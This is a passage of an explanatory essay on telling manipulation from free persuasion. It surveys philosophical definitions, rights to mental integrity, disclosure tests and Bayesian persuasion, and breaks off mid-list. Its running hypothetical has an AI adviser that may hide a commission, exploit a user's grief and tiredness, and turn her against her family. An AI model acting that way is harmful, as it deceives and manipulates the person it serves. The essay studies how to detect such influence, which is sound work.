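# Telling manipulation from free persuasion: process, outcome and counterfactual tests of belief change

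## What is the difference between persuading a mind and violating it?

People constantly change one another's beliefs, by argument, example, advertising, flattery and fraud. Manipulation is the usual name for a disputed kind of influence, one that is neither rational argument nor open force and that bypasses a person's reasoning, corrupts it or exploits its weak points. According to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the first philosophical papers on what the word means appeared only in the 1970s. Few followed until the 2000s, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Worries about online platforms and AI systems have since brought in many more authors, some of whom argue that people have a right to protection of their minds much like the right that protects their bodies. Enforcing such a right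 requires knowing which changes of belief violate it.

Suppose Ana owns a share of a family farm and is unsure whether to sell it. She discusses the decision with an AI adviser every evening for a month, and by the end she firmly believes she should sell. She has signed nothing yet, so only her mind has changed.

This would look like ordinary persuasion if we also learned the following facts. The adviser compared the farm's accounts with local land prices, and Ana could check both. It presented the case against selling without being asked. When she objected that rents were rising, it checked and conceded the point. Between conversations, she called her brothers and talked to a neighbour who had sold.

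Other facts would suggest that the adviser manipulated Ana. Perhaps the company that runs it takes a commission from the buyer and never mentioned it. Perhaps the adviser had worked out that Ana agrees to more when she is tired, and waited until the end of the evening to bring up selling. It may have mentioned her father's death each time she wavered, or hinted so often that her brothers were hiding something that she stopped ringing them.

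The adviser was warm, it repeated itself, it had to mention some considerations before others, and Ana came to look forward to the talks. We can conclude little from these facts alone, because they would fit a good friend as well as a good salesman.

In this case the adviser, or the company behind it, is the influencer and Ana is the target. The judge is whoever has to decide what kind of change took place, who could be Ana, a court, a researcher or another AI system. If the influencer changed Ana's belief in a way that the protection of minds forbids, the change is a breach.

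### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences someone through evidence and reasons that they can examine and reject. One example is the accounts and land prices that Ana could check for herself.

Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, understands coercion as the threatened or actual use of force, and is willing to extend the word to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. He points out that coerced people still have alternatives, such as paying a fine or going to jail. Coercion also tends to be open, because a threat works only if its target notices it. That openness makes it a poor way to change beliefs. A buyer who threatened to burn down the barn might get Ana's signature, but he would hardly convince her that his price was fair.

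To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. Lying is one way to do this, but a person can also deceive with true statements. Sunstein's example is a seller who truthfully tells a naïve buyer that the house has needed no repairs in ten years, while knowing that it will need many in the next six months.

Manipulation is harder to pin down. Sunstein offers a working definition, influence that does not respect the target's capacity to reflect and deliberate, and says himself that it misses some cases and catches a few too many. Philosophers have proposed a good many rivals, and Cohen suspects that no definition will succeed. Authors also disagree about whether deception is one kind of manipulation or a neighbour of it. The two at least come apart in one direction, as a story from Sunstein's family illustrates. His grandmother, who wanted a visit from a reluctant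 daughter-in-law, told her: "We'll probably die soon." Sunstein's mother felt manipulated, though he does not think that the old woman was trying to deceive anyone. (She and her husband lived for a very long time.)

The word "manipulation" is also ambiguous because it can mean psychological or situational manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow the case of a man named Smith whom the admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic has turned away. Smith climbs a water tower. The police, believing he is suicidal, talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, where the officer now has to admit him. Smith planted a false belief in the police, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. He also changed the admitting officer's situation so that admission was the only option left, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. Similarly, if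 the farm's buyer quietly bought up the only access road, Ana might conclude, perhaps rightly, that she had better sell. The buyer could have wronged her badly, but she would still have reasoned properly from the changed facts. A test for protecting minds therefore has to deal mainly with psychological manipulation.

### Everyday influence and wholesale reprogramming

In debates about free will, "manipulation" can mean something more drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes ordinary manipulation from global manipulation, in which someone programs or reprograms most or all of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means such as direct engineering of the brain, supernatural intervention or radical indoctrination. Philosophers use such cases in an argument about determinism, the view that earlier causes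 fix everything that happens. Most people feel that the victim of global manipulation does not act freely. If living in a deterministic world is relevantly similar to being that victim, then nobody in such a world acts freely either.

Ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, is extremely common. Cohen describes the first hour of an ordinary day. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to frighten yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains a white pigment added only to suggest cleanliness. You tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will show that she is truly grown up, and on the stairs you give a big smile to a landlord you need to keep happy. Cohen uses the word "manipulation" more broadly than many would, but even someone who rejects half of his examples will find the other half hard to live without.

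Ana's month belongs with the everyday cases when judged by the means used. Nobody touched her brain, and a relative or an estate agent might try any of the tactics on the suspicious list. The scale is less ordinary, because a single influencer had thirty evenings with her and could draw on all the earlier ones each time. That influencer may have changed more than her opinion about the sale, such as her trust in her brothers or in her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether ordinary manipulation does on a small scale what global manipulation does completely, and reports that few authors have explored it.

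### Calling it manipulation and calling it wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). It shows that if we define manipulation as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and also hold that manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone. Few people would accept that conclusion, and few would condemn an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is.

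Some writers hold that "manipulative", like "cruel", already implies a moral judgment. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it, because a manipulative act might be good. For example, someone might save a spouse from a serious health risk by manipulating her. He still thinks there is a presumption against such acts, and *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for it. The Kantian reason is that manipulation takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. The reason based on welfare is that the manipulator's choice replaces that of the person whose life is affected.

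Whether the adviser manipulated Ana is a separate question from whether she ended up better off. Suppose a swindler offers her a third of what her share is worth, and the adviser uses her guilt about her father to stop her from selling. She is better off, and many people would forgive the adviser, but it still manipulated her. A judge who looked only at whether she came out ahead would miss the manipulation. If honest argument instead leads her to sell just before land prices double, she is unlucky, but nobody has violated her mind.

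### Two proposed rights

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein argues that it is time to recognise this as a moral right. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a law against manipulation as such could easily be vague and forbid too much. He would start with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, reasoning that some manipulators are thieves. Such a law might well cover the adviser's undisclosed commission, but probably not the nightly mentions of Ana's father.

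In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas and his co-author Lisa Forsberg compare two cases. A well-meaning barista slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks down. Another slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who looks wheezy. Both interfere with a customer's body without consent, and to about the same degree, yet giving the antidepressant seems a more serious wrong, or at least a different one. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain why. Douglas and Forsberg doubted that a persuasive argument could infringe a right based on this duty, even if it was unsolicited and changed someone's mind a great deal. They left open how large an effect on the mind must be to infringe the right, and which means of influence count.

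Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) defends a right against some actions that alter people's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration. He bases the right on intuitions about cases and on self-ownership, arguing that if people own themselves, they own their minds. Drugs and brain stimulation without consent are the clearest infringements, but he also includes subliminal images and the loot boxes of computer games, which give out random prizes and so condition players to keep going. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the alteration must be significant, and presents mental interference as a separate category from manipulation, coercion and persuasion. So an action can infringe Douglas's right without being manipulation in Sunstein's sense, and some manipulation in Sunstein's sense may not infringe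 the right.

How serious an interference is may depend on what it alters. In a blog post about the book, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), Douglas suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, or simply because the person identifies with it, as someone might with an attachment to a long-dead friend. Ana's attachment to the farm could be important for the second reason even if it had little effect on the rest of her life. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects should also count towards how serious an interference is. If they do, Ana's cooling towards her brothers counts, whether or not the adviser was aiming at it.

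Other versions of the right are broader. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* analyses it as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and applies it to all "nonrational" interventions on a person's thinking.

### Two ways for a test to go wrong

In practice, the scope of any of these rights depends on the test a judge applies. A test that counts every influence other than reasons as a breach is too strict. It would cover smiling at a clerk and dressing up for a job interview, two of Cohen's examples. It would also cover some teaching. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who held that a teacher must sometimes give beginners a somewhat inaccurate notion of a hard theorem so that they can learn an easier matter first. A therapist who spends weeks winning a client's trust before raising the painful subject would also be in breach. Even argument would be affected, since people argue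 with feeling about things they care about.

A strict test can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If a court rules that Ana's belief came from manipulation, it tells her that her conviction does not count as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the writer Sarah Skwire's worry that when economists call ordinary marketing manipulative, the charge can become a way to override people's choices, especially those of people outside the elite.

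A test that counts only threats and lies as manipulation is too loose. In 2012, as Sunstein recounts, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users then wrote fewer posts of the kind they had been shown less of. The loose test could miss this influence, because Facebook did not threaten these users and a feed can consist entirely of sincere posts. It would also let the adviser exploit Ana's grief and tiredness indefinitely, provided that each of its statements was true. The danger of such a test is capture, in which the influencer comes to determine what the target believes while she still thinks she decides for herself.

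Sunstein and Cohen both insist that manipulation comes in degrees, but a court has to say yes or no. If it raises the threshold for finding manipulation, it protects more legitimate persuasion but also lets more manipulation through. Missed manipulation is the harder error to notice, because a manipulated person's new belief seems correct to her and she does not protest, whereas a teacher will protest if a court wrongly stops her from teaching.

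### Three places to look

The available tests differ in where the judge looks for the breach.

In a process test, the judge examines how the influencer changed the belief and finds a breach if the influence bypassed or corrupted the target's reasoning. In Ana's case, the judge would need a record of the thirty conversations, some knowledge of what the adviser had learned about her and what its makers had built it to achieve, and some idea of what went on in her mind as she listened.

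In an outcome test, the judge asks whether the target, Ana, would endorse the change in her belief on reflection. How far her opinion moved doesn't matter. The judge needs to know what Ana cares about, and what she would think of her new belief and how she came to hold it if she had the facts and time to consider them.

In a counterfactual test, the judge compares what the target believes now with what she would have believed without the influence. That requires a baseline, a version of events without the influence. It might be a month in which Ana talked to nobody about the farm, one in which she talked to her brothers, or one in which she talked to an adviser with no stake in the sale.

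Each test thus depends on what the judge knows, and the influencer may know more. The capability gap is the difference between the two in reasoning ability and knowledge. When a court examines a human estate agent's conduct with the help of expert witnesses, the gap is small and may even favour the court. AI advisers could widen it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI-generated content can already be as effective as human writing in influence experiments. If Ana's adviser understands land markets better than any expert witness and can predict her reactions better than her brothers can, whoever judges the case may be unable to follow the adviser's reasoning.

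## Did the influence bypass or corrupt the person's reasoning?

"Bypass" and "corrupt" are metaphors, so a judge applying a process test needs something more definite to look for. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation that would help, though most had actions in mind, such as buying or voting. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, explains why their work also applies to belief. We usually act on what we believe we have reason to do, so a manipulator usually influences our actions by interfering with how we respond to our reasons for belief. He adds that someone could interfere with our beliefs in this way with no further aim.

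### Bypassing deliberation

On the most literal reading, an influence is manipulative if it changes the target without any input from her deliberation. The ideal example is a subliminal message that makes a cinema audience want a Coke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. Philosophers therefore tend to invent their examples. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) borrows one in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a colleague into new values so that she will work harder.

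Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan works only if the voters infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him. Ordinary manipulators mostly work this way, so the literal test would miss nearly all of them. It would also wrongly include people who hit someone on the head or get them drunk. Renzo points out that these acts shut down deliberation, but nobody would call them manipulation (though drugging someone may well infringe Douglas's right against mental interference). Tom Sawyer, by contrast, manipulates his friends into painting a fence by pretending to enjoy it, and they make the decision themselves.

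Defenders of the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning can reply that it bypasses only the conscious part. The philosopher Eric Cave offers one version of this reply, which concerns appeals to unconscious motives, though he does not claim that all manipulation works this way. A more influential version concerns what the target notices.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence. The target is not aware of it, and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, stresses that the influence must actually stay hidden to meet their definition. If the target notices it, the influencer has only attempted manipulation.

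Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but acknowledges its attractions. Persuasion by argument and coercion by threat are both open, so hiddenness would neatly distinguish manipulation from both. It would also explain why manipulation threatens people's control over their own minds, since people can't scrutinise an influence they haven't noticed.

Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are easy to notice, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Radim Belohrad's reply, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the manipulator hides an intention even when the influence itself is plain. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while working to destroy him, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the whole family knows what the teenager wants. Hidden influence isn't always manipulation either. Klenk's example is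 a nurse who assists at your operation and influences you without your noticing.

Nagging is less of a problem for a test of belief than for a general definition of manipulation, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace need not believe that the child needs one. Theories that treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion also matter less for a test of belief, since such pressure can change what people do without changing what they believe. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who proposed an early version, describe a patient who takes a drug because he is afraid of upsetting his doctor, without being convinced that it is the best course.

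Guilt trips are a problem for this test even when it is applied only to beliefs. A son whose mother sighs about her empty evenings may come to believe that he has neglected her, though he sees that she is trying to make him feel guilty.

### Appeals to feeling

Joseph Raz's account covers the sighing mother. He wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A natural reading is that the manipulator brings non-rational influences into the target's deliberation. In Gorin's political example, officials want a law that will tighten their grip on power, so they frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the law as a security measure. The citizens deliberate about the law, but fear makes them give too much weight to safety.

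However, if every non-rational influence were manipulative, then a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet would be manipulative, since it gives most smokers no new information. Much moral persuasion would be manipulative too. For example, someone who invokes the Golden Rule is asking the listener to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way.

One repair is to count some appeals to feeling as rational, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we then need to know which ones, which is close to the question we started with. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a way to tell them apart. Following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, he holds that emotions direct attention, as when fear makes us notice a tornado. An emotion works properly when it draws our attention to things in proportion to their importance. By this standard, the photograph of the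 lung is fair to a smoker who has been giving the danger too little thought, while the officials' scare is unfair because it makes people pay more attention to safety than it deserves.

### Trickery

Noggle's full definition extends this idea to other mental states. He pictures a manipulator as someone who operates three levers in the target, her beliefs, desires and emotions, each of which has ideal settings:

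- A belief should be true, and she should attend to it only when it is relevant.
- Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- An emotion should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it.

Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack brings this up to make her anxious, because anxiety makes her easier to bully. He says nothing false, but he draws her attention to something that has nothing to do with the holidays.

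Other philosophers have proposed similar definitions. Anne Barnhill adds that the target falls short in a way that is typically not in her own interest. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good".

The definition correctly counts Iago as a manipulator, since he brings Othello to a false belief largely through hints and a misplaced handkerchief. It also doesn't rely on a list of forbidden techniques. Noggle observes that the same conditioning can be therapy or brainwashing, depending on which way the influencer means to move the target. Under this definition, you have not manipulated me if you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves.

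Gorin objects that a manipulator can use good reasons too. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and I spend the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust me. If you later found the plan in my diary, you could reasonably say that I had been manipulating you all along, even though I never offered you a bad reason. Gorin adds that I leave the country before I can tell the lie, to meet the objection that the coming lie gave you a reason to distrust me.

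Perhaps the manipulator tricks you by getting you to accept advice from someone insincere. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, considers a similar reply and finds it nearly circular, because it would in effect define manipulation as the attempt to make someone break a rule against letting herself be manipulated.

### Whose standard of a faulty belief?

When an influencer mistakes a true belief for a false one, or a fitting feeling for an excessive one, Noggle judges by the influencer's own standard. Lying works the same way, because a person who says what he thinks is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also argues that it makes little sense to forbid something that people cannot tell they are doing. An influencer can know what he takes to be true and relevant, but may be wrong about what really is. On many points it is also unclear that an objective standard exists.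 Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether an insult calls for anger or only annoyance.

Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, as does Sunstein in an earlier book. Barnhill thinks ordinary use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

The choice matters most when the influencer sincerely holds a false view. Noggle accepts that a racist who honestly shares the fears he spreads does not manipulate anyone. The racist can still be wrong to spread them, and may even be worse than a cynic who only pretends to be a racist. A colleague asked Noggle about an advertiser who believes in his own non-rational advertisements. Noggle gave the same answer, though he wondered whether such advertisers exist.

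The target of an influence may be unable to tell whether it is sincere. In one of Renzo's cases, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Al knows the claim is false and is acting out of dislike for Clint. In a second version, Al has collected his evidence carefully but is honestly mistaken. Bianca cannot tell the two situations apart, and she reasons equally well in both. Renzo argues that the manipulation still matters morally, because it moves liability for Bianca's attack on Clint from her to Al. But he grants that she is no less able to exercise her agency when Al deceives her than when he is honestly mistaken.

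Noggle's standard suits a judge who wants to know whom to blame, but it doesn't protect people from being misled by someone who is sincerely mistaken. An objective standard would protect them, but it could class any honest teacher who was mistaken about something as a manipulator. A court would also have to settle the disputed question itself before it could rule on how someone had argued. Noggle's standard seems safer for courts to enforce, since people can at least answer a sincere opponent.

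With an AI system, the party that gives the advice sincerely may not be the party that knows it is false. Suppose the company had trained Ana's adviser on figures that exaggerate the coming fall in land prices. The adviser would be as sincere as such a system can be when it warned her about the fall. The company manipulated her if it knew the figures were wrong, but if nobody knew, there is no manipulator by Noggle's standard.

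### Falling short of one's reasons

Several recent definitions keep the thought that manipulation is hostile to reason but drop the claim that it bypasses anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three of them:

- Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some kinds of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse.
- Gorin (2018) defines it as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that the target's rationality may survive intact.
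- Renzo (2025) defines it as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

The last clause of Renzo's definition is its most useful part. In his 2021 paper, he imagines someone who persuades a colleague to support anti-discrimination policies, but only as a way to impress the boss, so the colleague supports the right policies for the wrong reason. Similarly, selling might be best for Ana, but she might believe this only because of how the adviser used her grief.

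Under Gorin's definition, his plotter manipulates the target even though the advice is sound, because he gives it only for its effect and would have given bad advice if that had worked better. Renzo's definition seems not to count this as manipulation, because the target responds well to good reasons.

All three definitions depend on what counts as a reason. In another of Gorin's cases, a man named Jacques is convinced that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. By his own convictions, he responded to his reasons without a mistake. We can say that James made him fall short only if we appeal to reasons that Jacques did not recognise, which means deciding whether Jacques was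 right about the meaning of life.

### Carelessness and intent

Klenk thinks that all manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to respond to the reasons she has because she recognises them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as well as arguments. Klenk thinks the other definitions are wrong to focus on what a manipulator intends to do to the target.

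Klenk turns this into two conditions and says that an influencer who violates either one manipulates. First, the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Second, the method does reveal reasons. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true.

The first condition handles many of the cases that were problems for the other definitions. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that they care. She manipulates them, because she would have said something else if that had won more votes. A sulker who only wants to get his way also manipulates, even though he has never planned anything.

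The second condition seems too strong. If a teacher takes great care over a diagram that happens to confuse the class, her method reveals no reasons, so by the letter of Klenk's definition she has manipulated her pupils. Klenk could avoid this result by dropping the condition and relying on the idea of carelessness, since the teacher was not careless. But even under the first condition, influence can count as manipulation when the target reasoned perfectly. A voter who checks the politician's arguments and finds them sound has lost nothing that a right over one's own mind would protect. As a test for breach of that right, then, Klenk's account is more informative about the influencer's character than about the change of belief.

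Its main advantage is that it requires less intent. Marcia Baron had already argued that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what he wants, which he may not be aware of, and recklessness about how he gets it. This matters for software such as the algorithm described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones bring in more purchases or votes. It might settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or say that it does so in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers for taking too little care. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* instead starts from the target and treats manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. On this view, technology can enable an injustice whether or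 not it has intentions.

If the definition of manipulation includes intent, we need a way to identify intent in a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes intent from incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training, but it may never learn to act on that incentive. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective. One proposal the paper reviews counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them according to the system's own goals and world model. This is difficult to apply to a language model because its world model can seldom be inspected.

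### Framing

Cognitive biases are a problem for every version of the process test, because an influencer can exploit them with a single true sentence. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. Gorin builds a case on this effect, in which Ms Jackson is ninety and wants every treatment available. Her doctor thinks she has at most six months to live, and he has already decided not to give her one treatment that is expensive and, in his view, futile. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, and she "refuses" it. He has not lied or stirred up any irrational state in her, but has used a bias she already had.

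Defenders of nudges reply that framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to give the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Since she has to frame the choice somehow, they ask how doing it deliberately can be manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although people will always be subject to some non-rational influences, this does not by itself make it legitimate to use them on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview on an underground train so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse bumping the rival off the train.

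This defeats the argument from unavoidability, but the doctor still has to decide what to say. Jones could have kept still and left the bumping to chance. A doctor who knows how the two wordings affect patients has no such option, since using either one is now a choice. If she picks the wording that will produce the answer she wants, she is in Jones's position. But she could instead give both figures, or pick the wording that helps this patient understand the risk, and on Noggle's or Klenk's view she would not be manipulating anyone.

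Gorin imagines a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits the patient's own considered judgment. He calls this manipulation, though he sees nothing wrong with it. The wording alone therefore cannot settle whether framing is manipulative. Philosophers also have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

### The disclosure test

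In 2005 Alan Strudler described influence that works through a chain of events and succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain." He thought this was enough for manipulation, though not a complete account of it. It suggests a practical check, the disclosure test, which is whether the influence would still work if the target knew how and why the influencer was using it. If it wouldn't, the influence bypassed or corrupted the target's reasoning.

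Unlike the hidden-influence view, the test does not depend on what the target notices. A smoker may hardly notice the photograph on the packet, but the photograph passes if it would still move her once she knew its purpose. The candidate who quotes Scripture fails, since his voters would presumably lose interest if they knew what he thought of it.

Placebo-like influences also fail the test. Suppose a sugar pill eases a patient's pain only as long as she believes it contains a drug. One could accept the verdict, because the doctor did deceive her, and still debate whether the deception was wrong. Encouragement is a harder case. A coach tells a nervous swimmer that she is ready. He believes it, but he says it mainly because she will swim better if she believes it too. The remark might stop working if she knew that, yet few people would call the coach a manipulator.

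The test has the opposite problem with openly emotional influence: too much of it passes. A charity could print beneath its photograph of a hungry child that it chose the picture to move readers, and it might lose few donations. It seems right that this appeal passes. But the son with the sighing mother also knows how and why she is influencing him, and he still feels guilty, so her influence passes too. Noggle makes the general point that manipulation may succeed even when a person knows that someone is playing on his emotions.

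Disclosure can also lead people to reject good arguments. If Ana learned about the commission, she might reject the adviser's accurate land prices along with its hints about her brothers. A judge would therefore have to ask why the influence stopped working, not only whether it did. Asking the target is unreliable, because people often know little about what influenced them. Carroll and colleagues add that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can make them more likely to say yes.

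### The verdicts on Ana

The process tests give different results for the suspicious version of Ana's month, with its hidden commission, late-evening timing, mentions of her father and hints about her brothers. They also require different evidence.

| Version | Verdict | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation | No breach, since Ana listened and thought it over | Whether any part of the change happened without her deliberating |
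| Hidden influence | Breach through the commission and the timing; the remarks about her father count only if she missed the pattern | What she noticed, and what she could easily have noticed |
| Non-rational influence | Breach through grief and tiredness, and perhaps through the adviser's warmth as well | Which feelings moved her |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standard | Breach if the adviser thought that her brothers were honest or that her father's death was irrelevant | What the adviser took to be true, relevant and fitting |
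| Trickery, by an objective standard | Breach if her brothers were honest or her grief was beside the point, whatever the adviser thought | The truth about her brothers, and how much her father's memory should count |
| Falling short of reasons | Breach if the adviser meant to stop her weighing the sale properly, even if selling is wise | What reasons she had, which of them moved her, and what the adviser intended |
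| Carelessness | Breach if the adviser used whatever worked | What it would have done if its method had shown her no reasons |
| Disclosure | Breach if she would have stayed unsure had she known about the commission and the tactics | How she would have reacted, and why |

The adviser could also fail the carelessness test in the innocent version of the month, in which it showed Ana accounts that she could check and conceded her point about rents. If it did so only because candour wins over customers like her, Klenk would have to call its behaviour manipulation, even though it would mostly pass the other tests.

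A transcript of the thirty evenings would show when the adviser mentioned Ana's father and what it said about her brothers, but not what it was trying to do. Noggle lists what a judge must find out to decide whether one person manipulated another into anger. Adapted to Ana's grief, his list would include how much weight the adviser thought her father's death should have in the decision, how much weight it thought she was already giving the death, and what effect it expected from mentioning him again. Noggle considered such facts so hard to establish, even between people, that he advised against blaming or punishing manipulators and preferred to teach people to examine their own intentions.

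## Can true statements and valid arguments still steer someone?

Most process tests check for a flaw in the conversation or in the target's thinking, such as a lie, a hidden motive or a feeling given too much weight. But a persuader may be able to steer someone without any of these. Economists have worked out how far someone can steer a perfect reasoner with honest evidence.

### The prosecutor's inquiry

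Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. He studies its effect on people who understand where the information comes from and respond to it rationally. The standard example is in Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), *Bayesian Persuasion*, where a prosecutor wants a trial judge to convict as many defendants as possible. (The trial judge is the target here. Nobody in the example is applying a test.)

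The trial judge only wants to reach the right verdict. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Since she minds convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally, she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and the model assumes she convicts, as the prosecutor wants.) Without further evidence, she acquits everyone.

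The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, and the trial judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. His best design always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns it with probability 3/7 for an innocent one.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after this result is

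0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the trial judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

| Inquiry | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

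The trick works because rational updating restricts only the average of her later beliefs, which must equal the belief she started with: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can choose how her beliefs spread around that average. He lets her become certain that 40 defendants are innocent, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. For the other 60, he raises her belief in their guilt to exactly 0.5, the minimum she needs to convict. If his inquiry accused even slightly more innocent people, a "guilty" result would leave her belief below 0.5, and she would convict nobody.

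The inquiry does not make the trial judge more accurate. She judges 70 defendants correctly with or without it, but with it her 30 mistakes are convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

This case passes nearly every process test. She deliberated, no emotion distorted her judgment, and her belief is correct, since the probability of guilt really is 0.5. The prosecutor also passes the disclosure test, because she already knows how and why he is influencing her. He might be manipulative under Klenk's carelessness condition, since he picked the design for the convictions it would produce, but that is a fault in him and not in her thinking. He controlled which questions got an answer, which is more like buying up the access road to Ana's farm than deceiving Ana about the farm.

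All this assumes that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this is sometimes realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Even if the prosecutor could hide results, he would do no better, provided that the trial judge can verify what he does reveal and knows which inquiry he ran, because she can then treat his silence as bad news for his case.

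### Choosing which truths to tell

The prosecutor can win more convictions if the trial judge misunderstands how the evidence reached her. Suppose a forensic test is always positive for guilty defendants and wrongly positive for one innocent defendant in ten. The judge believes the prosecutor ran it once, but he runs it up to ten times on each defendant and reports only a positive result. If the errors are independent, about 65% of innocent defendants will test positive at least once, and she will convict about 76 defendants out of 100. She thinks each of them has an 81% chance of being guilty, when the real figure is 40%. Every result he reports is genuine, and her arithmetic is correct for the evidence she thinks she has.

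This fails the disclosure test, because she would acquit if she knew about the repeated tests. But to apply the disclosure test, a judge would have to find out about results that nobody reported.

In this example the prosecutor doesn't care who is guilty. According to Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, holding back true evidence can be manipulative even when the influencer sincerely believes what she is arguing for. He imagines a woman defending a strongly pro-choice position to a man who doesn't know certain facts about fetal development. She expects that he would take these facts as a reason for caution. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and therefore never mentions them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

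- The influencer aims to persuade the target of a claim.
- She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
- She knows something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves this out because she fears it would mislead him.
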